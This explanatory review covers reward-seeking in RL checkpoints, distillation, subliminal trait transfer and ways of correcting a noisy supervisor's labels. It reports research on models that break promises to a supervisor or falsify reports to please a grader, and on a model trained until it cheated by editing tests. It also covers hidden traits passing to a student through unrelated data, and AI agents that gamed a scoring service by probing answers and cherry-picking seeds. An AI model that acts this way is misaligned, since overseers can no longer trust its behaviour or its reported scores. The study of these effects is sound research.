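Early learning may also occur in reinforcement learning, where a model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) examines training in which some of the grader's reference answers are wrong. Its analysis suggests that early in training, correct answers become more likely even on the problems with wrong reference answers, because the model carries over what it learns from the other problems.

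A model can also learn what its grader rewards and aim for that, which is different from reproducing the grader's labels. A student that imitates the chemistry grader predicts that someone else's long wrong answer will pass. A model that aims for high marks from the same grader writes longer answers itself, but may be unable to predict how the grader would mark anyone else's work.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this tendency grows with training by comparing four checkpoints (saved copies) from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

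The researchers changed the checkpoints' beliefs by finetuning them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. They trained one copy of a checkpoint on documents describing a grader that rewards one style of Python code and users who prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If both copies write in the style the grader supposedly rewards, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

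The grader's and users' preferences should conflict, because in early tests that stated only one preference, models often inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model that had learned only that the grader likes a certain style might use that style to please users.

Højmark and colleagues did this for every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU laws. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whoever the other party was. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, the checkpoints changed much less. The rise in siding with the grader was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

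The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
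| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's behaviour depended much more than the early one's on what it believed the grader wanted. It wasn't simply less honest, since it broke fewer promises than the early checkpoint when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The early checkpoint already slightly favoured what it believed the grader wanted, so the results don't show a model that first followed its developers and later stopped. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

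To check the method, the researchers trained versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, although the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The researchers also tested a version that another group had trained on coding tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short Python tasks, this version shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

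The evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. The invented documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. For example, both versions of the honesty documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises. But ordinary training scores would not have revealed the tendency's growth, because a model that follows the grader and one that follows its developers behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

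## What distillation shows about what passes from teacher to student

Distillation trains a student to stand in for its teacher by copying it. Students usually fall short of a near-perfect copy, even though they often have enough capacity to make one and are rewarded only for matching the teacher. They also sometimes learn things that nobody meant to teach them.

### What a teacher's probabilities add to its answers

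Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its usual form. A classifier computes a score z for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of answer i = exp(zᵢ/T) / sum of exp(zⱼ/T) over all answers j

T is the temperature, normally 1. A hard label gives only the teacher's top answer, while a soft label gives its probability for every answer. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, a good classifier is unlikely to mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, and far less likely to mistake it for a carrot. Suppose the teacher's scores for car, garbage truck and carrot are 10, 4 and 0.

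| Label | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Soft label, T = 1 | 99.75% | 0.25% | 0.005% |
| Soft label, T = 4 | 76.6% | 17.1% | 6.3% |

At a temperature of 1, the difference between the teacher's probabilities for truck and carrot has almost no effect on the student's loss. A higher temperature makes the difference large enough to learn from. The student trains at the same high temperature used for the teacher's labels, then goes back to 1 when it answers questions.

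On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large teacher network made 67 test errors and a smaller student network made 146. When the student was also trained to match the teacher's soft labels, it made 74. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training images, and the student recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test. After they increased its bias toward answering "3", by an amount they chose using the test results, it recognised 98.6% of them. The student had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

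When the teacher is fallible, this extra information can help or harm. If a grading model passes a long wrong answer with a probability of only 55%, the soft label shows that the mark is doubtful. But suppose the model fails another long wrong answer and gives it a 45% chance of passing, when it would give a short wrong answer only 5%. The mark is correct, but the soft label still contains the model's bias towards length.

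### Students that outperform an identical teacher

In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) gave the student the same design and size as its teacher. They trained DenseNet image networks of four sizes on the correct labels for the 100-category set of tiny photographs, then trained a fresh copy of each on its teacher's soft labels alone. They also tried shuffled soft labels, which kept the probability of the teacher's top answer and randomly reassigned the rest among the other answers.

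| Teacher's test error | Student's error, soft labels | Student's error, shuffled soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| 18.25% | 16.95% | 17.84% |
| 17.69% | 16.69% | 17.43% |
| 17.16% | 16.36% | 16.84% |
| 16.87% | 16.00% | 16.34% |

Every student beat its teacher. Shuffling the teacher's predictions destroys the information that a truck is more like a car than a carrot, yet students kept between about a quarter and three fifths of the gain. So part of the benefit must come from something simpler, such as how confident the teacher was about each image.

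The results were less consistent elsewhere. On the ten-category photographs, three of eight students did slightly worse than their teachers. Two language models improved at predicting text, but only when they trained on the real text as well as the teacher's outputs.

Furlanello and colleagues also trained DenseNet students on the outputs of weaker teachers with a different design. A teacher with a 30.05% error produced a student with a 24.93% error, while the same DenseNet trained on correct labels had a 17.69% error, so the PGR was about 0.4. A better teacher, with a 19.08% error, produced a student with a 16.79% error, lower than with correct labels, for a PGR of about 1.6. Soft labels from a worse model can therefore train a student better than correct labels do, at least when each correct label is a single word per picture.

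We can learn little about inherited error from these experiments, though, because the teachers generally got all of their own training images right. The students trained on the same images, so they had few wrong answers to copy. The basic effect has held up in newer work. In *Teacher-student training improves accuracy and efficiency of machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025), a student predicted the forces between atoms with about 10% less error than a teacher of the same size. The student learned from correct values as well as the teacher's outputs, and it only matched the teacher until the researchers varied the weights on different parts of the loss during training.

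### How incomplete the copying is

A student that copied its teacher perfectly could not outperform it, so born-again students, which do outperform their teachers, must be copying imperfectly. Stanton and colleagues measured how often students and teachers agree. On handwritten digits, a small network with enough training images agreed with a teacher of the same architecture on over 99% of test items, and was no more accurate than the teacher. On the 100-category photographs, agreement between larger networks that also shared an architecture stayed below 80%. Adding artificial images to the training set increased agreement but made the student less accurate, because it had been better than its teacher and was becoming more like it.

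When the researchers averaged the predictions of several networks to form the teacher, it was much more accurate than the student, so closer copying usually helped. Even then, the highest agreement they reached with a teacher made of five networks was about 86%. Students trained to copy a completely different teacher often agreed with the original one nearly as much, so much of this agreement didn't come from copying.

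A student with the teacher's architecture could match it perfectly by having the same weights, so lack of capacity can't explain the failure. Stanton and colleagues found that training didn't reach such a match. One student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the training images after 300 passes through them, and on 83% after 5,000. They then started students at points between random weights and the teacher's final weights. Students that started a quarter of the way to the teacher's weights still matched it poorly, but those that started three eighths of the way reached nearly 100% agreement.

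These findings weaken the prediction that a capable student with enough labels will copy its teacher perfectly. Even a student that can represent the teacher's rule won't learn it if ordinary training doesn't find it.

Later studies also find incomplete copying, but they differ on how much it matters. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that, among identical students trained on small datasets, those that agreed more with their teachers gained more from distillation, though agreement always fell short of 100%. For language models, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that distillation made students' reasoning more like their teachers' than ordinary finetuning did, but this similarity was only weakly related to performance, and the relationship was not statistically significant. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*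 (2026) found that distillation introduces systematic distortions, whatever the teacher's strengths. Some of a distilled student's mistakes may therefore come from distillation itself rather than from the teacher or the student's own limits.

### Why one more round can help and ten can hurt

In self-distillation, a student model learns from the predictions of a teacher with the same design. The student can outperform the teacher even though it gets no new information about the task. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) gave the first theoretical explanation. In the paper's setup, a model learns the smoothest function that fits its labels to within a set tolerance, and each round's predictions become the labels for the next.

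The function is a sum of patterns, from broad to fine. Each round multiplies a pattern's strength by d/(c + d), where d is larger for broader patterns and c depends on how much smoothing the tolerance allows. If c stays at 1, a broad pattern with d = 9 keeps 90% of its strength each round and a fine one with d = 1 keeps 50%. After three rounds, 73% of the broad pattern and 12.5% of the fine one remain; after ten, 35% and 0.1% remain. In the full theory, c changes between rounds, but the fine patterns still fade faster.

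Noise in individual labels tends to show up in fine patterns, so the first rounds of distillation remove more noise than signal. Later rounds also remove parts of the target, and eventually the labels become so weak that a flat line fits them within the allowed error. Mobahi and colleagues saw this with 11 noisy points from a sine wave. The fit improved, then became too smooth, and collapsed after four rounds. With image networks, accuracy on new images also rose and then declined over more than ten rounds.

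Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, asked what happens when the original labels contain errors. As a simplified example, suppose a model's prediction for each exam answer is halfway between that answer's own label and the average label for similar answers. The teacher model learns from the grader's marks, and the student model then learns from the teacher's probabilities.

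One group consists of good answers, 30% of which the grader failed at random. The other consists of long wrong answers, 80% of which a biased grader passed.

| Answer | Grader's mark | Teacher's probability of a pass | Student's probability of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, rightly passed | Pass | 0.85 | 0.775 |
| Good, wrongly failed | Fail | 0.35 | 0.525 |
| Long and wrong, wrongly passed | Pass | 0.90 | 0.85 |
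| Long and wrong, rightly failed | Fail | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The student passes the good answers that the grader failed by accident, even though the teacher still fails them. Hard labels would have repeated the "fail" marks, and the student would have made no progress. The same averaging does harm on the long wrong answers, because the student loses the few correct marks from the biased grader that the teacher had kept.

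Das and Sanghavi proved that, under strong assumptions and within a certain range of random label error rates, the teacher gets every mislabelled item wrong while the student gets everything right. In one setting, their guarantee covers rates from about 38% to 44%. At lower rates the teacher can already be perfect, and at higher rates the student fails too.

The experiments used photographs and trained only the last layer of a network. On a dataset with 257 categories, the student was no better than its teacher when all labels were correct. With 10%, 30% and 50% of the labels corrupted at random, it was better by 2.5, 6.1 and 8.5 percentage points. It also outperformed the teacher when the errors fell on easily confused categories. But in all of these tests the correct label was the most common one for each category, so none included an error like the biased grader's.

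More surprisingly, the best student trained against the original labels instead of just ignoring them. Training puts weight ξ on matching the teacher and 1 − ξ on matching the original labels, and people normally choose a ξ between 0 and 1. With half of the labels corrupted, a ξ of 1.5, which gives the labels a weight of −0.5, increased the gain from 8.5 to 10.0 points. In the exam example, this weighting would change the student's training target for a wrongly failed good answer from 0.35 to 1.5 × 0.35 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.525. It would also raise the target for a long wrong answer that the grader rightly failed from 0.40 to 0.60, so the method also reinforces the majority's mistake.

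In *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, Jeong and Chung (2024) extended the theory to many categories and reached similar conclusions. Self-distillation averages the labels of similar items, which helps for a few rounds and then begins to blur the categories. They found that when many labels are wrong, it is better to do a single round in which the student treats the teacher's top two answers as equally likely.

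### How a student can beat every expert it imitates

A student trained by several teachers can do better than all of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained language-model-style networks with 50 million parameters to predict the next move in chess games from the website Lichess. One network trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The networks were given moves and results, but not ratings or the rules of chess. Zhang and colleagues then rated each network by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program.

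The first two networks reached a rating of around 1500, but only when they chose moves at a temperature close to zero. At a temperature of 1, a network plays each move with the probability it assigns to the players making that move. Near zero, it almost always plays the move with the highest probability.

Suppose three players face the same kind of position. Each finds the best move 40% of the time and otherwise makes a favourite blunder, different for each player. Across their games, the best move then appears 40% of the time and each blunder 20%. A student that imitates these proportions is exactly as good as the players, but one that always chooses the most common move plays the best move every time. The low temperature in effect takes a majority vote among the players, much as random labelling errors average out in a classifier.

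Zhang and colleagues proved that a student that reproduces the mixture exactly can't outperform its best expert, because its average result is the average of theirs. Lowering the temperature can let the student do better, but only if the most common answer is better than what the best expert achieves.

A low temperature removes individual players' mistakes, but if the three players share the same blunder, it makes up 60% of the moves and a low-temperature student plays it every time. The student then does worse than any of the players, who avoid the blunder 40% of the time.

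This may be why the third network did not exceed 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes scattered mistakes, but that a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player in more than scattered mistakes. In support, they found that moves varied less in the datasets with stronger players. They could measure this only in positions that occur often, mainly openings and endgames, so the finding doesn't establish that shared errors caused the failure.

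The improvement in the first network came mostly from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per position on average, but by more than 5 in some. It also chose Stockfish's preferred move 30% of the time, up from 23%. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors in this way doesn't produce ideas that no expert could have had.

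In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat this denoising as one of three ways a model can outperform its sources, alongside what they call skill selection and skill generalization. In experiments with simulated experts who each know different facts, they again found that diversity in the training data helps.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all these cases the student takes something from the teacher's answers to the task. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can also take on a trait that has nothing to do with the task, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) and *Mechanist* (2026) describe the standard experiment:

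1. Researchers give a language model a trait, for example with the instruction "You are obsessed with cats".
2. They ask this teacher to do something unrelated, such as continuing the sequence 845, 778, 982.
3. They discard outputs with formatting faults or any possible link to the trait.
4. They finetune a student on the remaining numbers. It starts from the same base model as the teacher but doesn't get the instruction about cats.
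5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

In some cases, the student names the teacher's favorite animal much more often than it did before training. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Teachers that acquired the trait through finetuning rather than an instruction could also pass it on.

A model with two weights, w₁ and w₂, shows why a shared starting point matters. Its answer to number questions is w₁ + w₂, its preference for cats is w₁, and both weights start at zero. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises w₁ to 1, which also changes its answer to number questions from 0 to 1. The student also starts with both weights at zero and is trained to give the teacher's answer. Both weights affect that answer equally, so training raises each to 0.5. The student now matches the teacher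 on number questions and has half the teacher's preference for cats.

In a student from a different base model, the answer to number questions might still be w₁ + w₂ while the liking for cats is w₁ − w₂. This student learns the same weights and the same numbers, but its liking for cats stays at zero.

In the general case, let δ be a small change to the teacher's weights, and let a be the list of how strongly each weight affects the answer to some question. When a student with the same starting weights takes a small training step to match the teacher's answer, that step is proportional to a(a·δ). Its overlap with δ is therefore proportional to (a·δ)², which can't be negative. So whatever the question is about, the step can't move the student away from the teacher along the direction of δ. If δ was a small training step towards liking cats, the student's liking for cats can't fall. But the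 calculation doesn't show that it will rise noticeably, because a student with billions of weights could match the teacher's numbers in many other ways. The argument also applies only loosely to a teacher that was given an instruction, because its weights haven't changed.

This seems to conflict with another of Stanton and colleagues' results. Students that started from the same random weights as their teachers agreed with them no more often than students that started from different random weights (77.1% against 77.2%). The results probably differ because of how far the teachers had moved from the shared starting point. Stanton and colleagues' teachers had gone through their entire training since that point, while a teacher made to favor cats is a finished model with a small alteration. In Stanton and colleagues' experiments, students that started close enough to the finished teacher did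 match it.

### How robust the effect is

Later experiments found limits to this effect. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) tested teachers given an instruction, using four models, and found meaningful transfer in only one. Transfer failed for more complicated traits, such as a tendency to state that AI is superior to humans. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect is typically absent when training adjusts all of the student's weights, but can be strong with low-rank adaptation, which restricts how the weights can change, or with explicit penalties for changing them. More data also strengthened the effect.

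Feng and colleagues suggest that these restrictions favour simple solutions. A student that can change freely may learn the teacher's numbers directly, but one that can make only a simple change may fit many of them at once by becoming slightly more like the cat-loving model. If so, the preference for simple patterns that removes label noise in self-distillation can also help a student pick up a hidden trait.

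According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced most of the signal in the data to a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different traits would have written something different. Hiding those tokens from the student mostly removed the effect. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites a rival explanation, that the model internally links the tokens for certain numbers to those for certain animals. It also cites work showing that adding one fixed direction to the student's activations reproduces the change in its preferences fairly well.

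*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) likewise found a simple signal spread across much of the network. In one experiment, students had to match only a random selection of the numbers in the teacher's internal state. Those that matched 500 or more picked up a preference for cats almost as strong as the teacher's, and the transfer largely disappeared only when students matched a single number.

The student may not pick up exactly the same trait as the teacher. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), each teacher favoured one of 30 colours, and students often developed a stronger preference for related colours as well. A shared base model is not always necessary for traits to transfer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) says that the effect is most consistent when both models derive from the same one, but cites work by Draganov and colleagues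 in which traits passed between different models when the questions covered a wide range of subjects.

The closest case to a grader is *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where the teacher is a judge model with a hidden preference. It scores the student's own outputs, and the student never sees anything the teacher wrote. The student still picked up the preference through the scores. The effect vanished when the experimenters removed the differences between this judge's scores and those of a judge without the preference. They also detected no transfer from a judge with the same preference but a different base model, because that judge favoured different outputs.

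A chemistry grader built from the same base model as its student might pass on a preference unrelated to chemistry, even if nobody could find an error in its marks. This effect probably explains little of the copying in most weak-to-strong experiments, because the supervisor and student are different models. It is a more realistic concern when developers use one version of a model to train or grade another.

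## Correcting for the supervisor's errors

A developer who knows that a supervisor makes mistakes can drop some of its labels, change them, or change how strongly the student has to fit them. Each option requires an assumption about where the mistakes are, because they can't be identified from the labels alone. The simplest assumption is that the errors are scattered and the student only needs to be kept from fitting them. Burns and colleagues tried several standard techniques for doing this, including a loss function designed for noisy labels, tighter limits on how the student's weights could change, and a term that rewarded the student for giving the same answer when a question was reworded. None improved on plain training. Keeping only the 5% to 20% of labels the supervisor was most confident about helped when around 60% of the labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were.

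### The auxiliary confidence loss

On language tasks, Burns and colleagues had much more success with the auxiliary confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own answers. Let g(x) be the probability of a pass that the supervisor gives to item x, and h(x) the student's. Let ĥ(x) be the student's probability rounded to a definite answer, which is 1 if h(x) is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. Writing CE for cross-entropy, the loss is

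(1 − α) · CE(h(x), g(x)) + α · CE(h(x), ĥ(x))

This is the same as ordinary training with (1 − α)·g(x) + α·ĥ(x) as the label.

Suppose the grader is a model that gives a long wrong answer an 80% chance of deserving a pass, while the student gives it 30%. With a threshold of one half, the student's 30% rounds to 0, a fail.

| α | Label the student trains on |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain training) | 0.80 |
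| 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 |

Plain training moves the student's estimate from 0.30 towards a pass. When α is 0.5, the estimate rises no further than 0.40, which is still a fail. When α is 0.75, the student becomes more confident that the answer is wrong.

Burns and colleagues raised α from zero to its maximum over the first 20% of training, with a maximum of 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Once α reaches 0.5, the combined label favors the student's current answer unless the supervisor is completely certain of the opposite. From then on, the supervisor's label for an item can hardly ever reverse the student's answer to it directly, although training on other items still can. The largest students reach this point about 13% of the way through training, so the method depends on their answers being mostly right by then.

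Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that exactly half of the items in each batch counted as positive, which suited their balanced datasets. In an exam where 80% of answers deserve to pass, the same rule would push the student model to fail many good answers.

The confidence loss raised median PGR on the 22 language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The researchers had tuned their methods on smaller models and eight of the datasets, so this was largely a fresh test. In a few cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched its supervisor's labels.

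The gains were much less reliable elsewhere. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than with plain training, and the loss sometimes hurt performance when student and supervisor were close in size. EleutherAI saw no clear benefit in its replication. It estimates that its models fall in a range where the original study also found little effect, which may explain the result.

### When the student is the one that is wrong

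The confidence loss treats a disagreement the same way whether the supervisor or the student is right. Suppose the supervisor correctly gives a bad answer a 20% chance of deserving a pass, and the student gives it 60%. With α at 0.75, the student trains on a label of 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80. Plain training would have corrected the student's mistake, but the confidence loss reinforces it.

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) tested the confidence loss on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student with two supervisors. The tasks were science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), and questions about a passage that require common sense (CosmosQA). The table gives PGR for plain training, the confidence loss, and the paper's selective method.

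| Supervisor | Task | Plain | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.15 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 1.8B | SciQ | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Qwen 1.8B | BoolQ | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 1.8B | CosmosQA | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

On BoolQ with the GPT-2 supervisor, the confidence loss left the student less accurate than its supervisor. Plain training had only got this student to 66% accuracy, so the loss probably reinforced many of the student's own mistakes. With the better supervisor, the loss helped on this task.

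In the selective method, Lang, Huang and Li estimate when the student's confidence is justified. They check which questions the student answers correctly in a separate dataset with correct labels, then train it to predict whether it will get new questions right. For example, the student predicted a 99.6% chance that it knew whether cancer is the disease that occurs when the cell cycle is no longer regulated, but a 13.4% chance that it knew whether "acid snow" forms when nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolve in rain. The student trains on its own answer when the predicted chance is above 80%. Otherwise it trains on the supervisor's label, blended slightly with the labels of similar items. Without the prediction step, PGR on CosmosQA fell from 0.45 to 0.21, no better than plain training.

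Confident mistakes are especially hard to correct when the supervisor is unsure. Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, measure the share of a student's errors that it makes confidently on items where the supervisor is close to 50–50. They call this "blind-spot deception", although the measure doesn't require intent to deceive. In four ways of training on human preferences, this share was most strongly associated with how much the student's confidence varied. They didn't test the confidence loss, but it would reinforce these mistakes most easily, because the supervisor's label does little to counteract them.

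A student can also seem to have overcome its supervisor's errors on one dataset and still do badly on another. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one set of preferences and tested them on others of the same general kind. In one case, a student trained with the confidence loss had a PGR of about 15 on the original data, which is possible only because the supervisor and ceiling had almost the same score. On a different dataset about harmlessness, the student scored 0.39 points below its supervisor. Le and colleagues suspect that training on flawed labels pulls the student's internal representations towards the peculiarities of one dataset. They added a penalty for moving far from the pretrained representations, and this method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. The penalty helps only if those representations already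 suit the task, and one student trained with it still scored 2.61 points below its supervisor on new data.

### Learning which labels to trust

*Trust Functions* (June 2026) leaves the training loss alone and selects which labels to use. The method has four steps:

1. The supervisor answers questions from a dataset with known correct answers, and the researchers mark each of its answers right or wrong.
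2. They record the supervisor's last-layer activations as it finishes each answer, and train a small network to predict from these whether the answer is right. This network is the trust function.
3. The supervisor labels the new dataset, for which no correct answers are available, and the trust function scores each label.
4. The student trains only on the labels with the highest scores.

The clean labels don't have to come from the new dataset. For general knowledge, the researchers trained the trust function on one collection of multiple-choice questions and applied it to five others. For mathematics, they trained it on one set of problems, used it to select answers to a harder set, and tested the student on competition problems. For chess, however, they used labelled puzzles from the same collection as the unlabelled ones.

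The table shows accuracy for some of the largest gaps between supervisor and student. "Random labels" are a random selection of the supervisor's labels (in mathematics, matched for difficulty), and all three training sets in each row are the same size.

| Task and models | Supervisor | Untrained student | Random labels | Trusted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
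| Knowledge, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3 1.7B to 8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

PGR would be misleading here because the untrained OLMo2 student in the first row is already so far ahead of its supervisor that it would have a PGR of 0.81 before learning anything from the labels. The paper therefore measures progress from the untrained student's score. On this measure, random labels produced 12% of the gain that correct labels would have produced, and trusted labels produced 96%.

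On the knowledge tasks, students trained on trusted labels did about as well as those trained on correct labels in five of eight pairings, and significantly better in one. Choosing the labels the supervisor was most confident about worked less well. For the Qwen3 student in the second row, it gave 85.7%, slightly below random selection. The supervisor's activations evidently held information about its mistakes that its stated probabilities didn't, but extracting it required clean labels.

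The trust function worked less well when the task format changed, for instance from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It also needs access to the supervisor's activations, so it can't be applied directly to a human grader.

The paper also shows how to decide how many labels to keep, using a small set of clean labels from the new dataset. The cutoff is the lowest trust score at which the estimated error rate, plus a margin for chance, stays below a limit. With a limit of 10%, this kept about 16% of the labels in one test. If 5% of the labels above the cutoff are wrong in the clean sample, the sample needs about 600 such labels for 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 10%. This calculation ignores the extra chance of error from trying many cutoffs.

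Even perfect filtering may not remove a bias. Suppose the chemistry grader passes every long wrong answer and the trust function filters out all of these mistakes. The long answers that remain are all correct and all have pass marks, so "pass anything long" still fits the student's training data perfectly. Copying the bias no longer helps the student match the labels, but it doesn't hurt either. If the grader fails even a fifth of the long wrong answers, the filter keeps those correct marks, and they show the student that long answers can fail.

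### Filtering towards easier items

A supervisor is more often right about easy items, so choosing its most reliable labels also gives the student easier items to practise on. In chess, the trust function selected puzzles with lower difficulty ratings than random selection did. To see how much this mattered, the researchers trained students on randomly selected labels for puzzles with the same spread of difficulty as the trusted ones.

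| Student | Random labels | Random labels, matched for difficulty | Trusted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 22.1% | 24.8% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 27.0% | 29.7% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.7% | 32.7% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 38.1% | 35.9% | 44.1% |

Easier puzzles account for about four fifths of the smallest student's gain and a third of the next one's. They don't explain the gains of the two largest students, which did slightly worse on easier puzzles with ordinary labels.

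The researchers also used the dataset's official best moves to replace the 4.7% of trusted labels that counted as wrong, and every student got slightly worse. The chess program Stockfish often rated the supervisor's move above the official one, so some of the replaced labels were good.

Training on easy items is a problem if the student will be used on hard ones. Burns and colleagues finetuned models on easy chess puzzles with correct labels. The models did well on average, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse. A filter that keeps only the items a weak supervisor can label reliably might have the same effect.

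Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, look for items that are useful as well as reliably labelled. In their account, some items contain an easy pattern that the supervisor can use, some a hard pattern that only the student can use, and some both. For example, an exam answer might give the right final formula, which a weak grader can check, along with a subtle derivation. The grader marks the answer correctly because of the formula, and the student can learn from the mark what a good derivation looks like. The student can then judge answers that contain only a derivation.

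To find these items without correct labels, Shin and colleagues first set aside the items the supervisor labels with low confidence, which they assume contain only the hard pattern. From the rest, they pick the items most similar to those set aside. This works if the supervisor is unsure where it is likely to be wrong. A grader that confidently passes long wrong answers doesn't meet this condition, because its mistakes look like reliable labels.

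### Modelling the supervisor's mistakes

One can estimate how likely each label is to be wrong and adjust it, instead of dropping the doubtful ones. EM Posterior, one of the methods Claude agents found in the study by Wen and colleagues, does this for pairs of chatbot replies, where the label is the reply the supervisor prefers. It is named after expectation–maximization, the kind of procedure Dawid and Skene used to estimate several observers' error rates.

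1. Before any training, the student compares the two replies several times, with different wordings of the question and with the replies in both orders. The average result is its prior, a first estimate of which reply is better.
2. The method fits an error model, which estimates how often the supervisor picks reply A when A is better and when B is better. These rates vary from item to item, depending on the supervisor's confidence, the student's average opinion, how stable that opinion is across wordings, and whether the two models agree. The fit uses no correct labels. It looks for the error rates that make the supervisor's labels most probable, given the student's prior.
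3. Bayes' rule combines the prior, the label and the error rates into a corrected probability that each reply is better.
4. The student trains on these probabilities. The method then refits the error model using the trained student's predictions, recalculates the probabilities, and goes through this cycle twice.

In the chemistry example, suppose the student initially gives each of two answers, one short and one long, a 30% chance of being right. The grader passes both, but the error model has estimated that the grader is unreliable on long answers.

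| Answer | Grader passes it if right | Grader passes it if wrong | Student's prior | Corrected probability that it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 95% | 5% | 30% | 89% |
| Long | 95% | 80% | 30% | 34% |

For the long answer, the calculation is 0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.34. The pass mark reverses the student's prediction for the short answer but has almost no effect on its prediction for the long one. The confidence loss can't make this distinction, because it gives the supervisor's labels the same weight on every item.

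The error model can only learn that the grader is unreliable on long answers from the student's predictions. The student must therefore already assign a low probability of being correct to many of the long answers that the grader passes. If the student also predicts that long answers are usually right, its predictions match the grader's labels, and the error model estimates that the grader is accurate.

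EM Posterior reached a PGR of 0.78, compared with 0.23 for the best hand-tuned method and 0.97 for the agents' best. Another of the agents' methods scored 0.93 without an explicit error model. It found a direction in the student's activations that seemed to track which reply was better, and gave more weight to labels that agreed with that direction. It then adjusted the student to be confident and to prefer the same reply whichever came first.

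A simpler method scored 0.75 by keeping half of the labels, mainly those that were easiest to predict from the student's activations and that matched the labels of similar items. This should remove scattered errors but keep consistent ones, since a biased supervisor's labels are easy to predict. The high score may mean that this supervisor's errors were mostly scattered, in which case the method could do much worse with a consistently biased supervisor.

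### How much the scores show

All of these scores come from one pair of small Qwen models. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a service that returned a PGR. In effect, they developed their methods on the test set. Some trained many copies of a model with different random seeds and kept the one with the best score. Some changed the answer to a single question and checked whether the PGR went up, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic disqualified the gamed entries it detected, but even honest tuning against the same test data tends to inflate a score.

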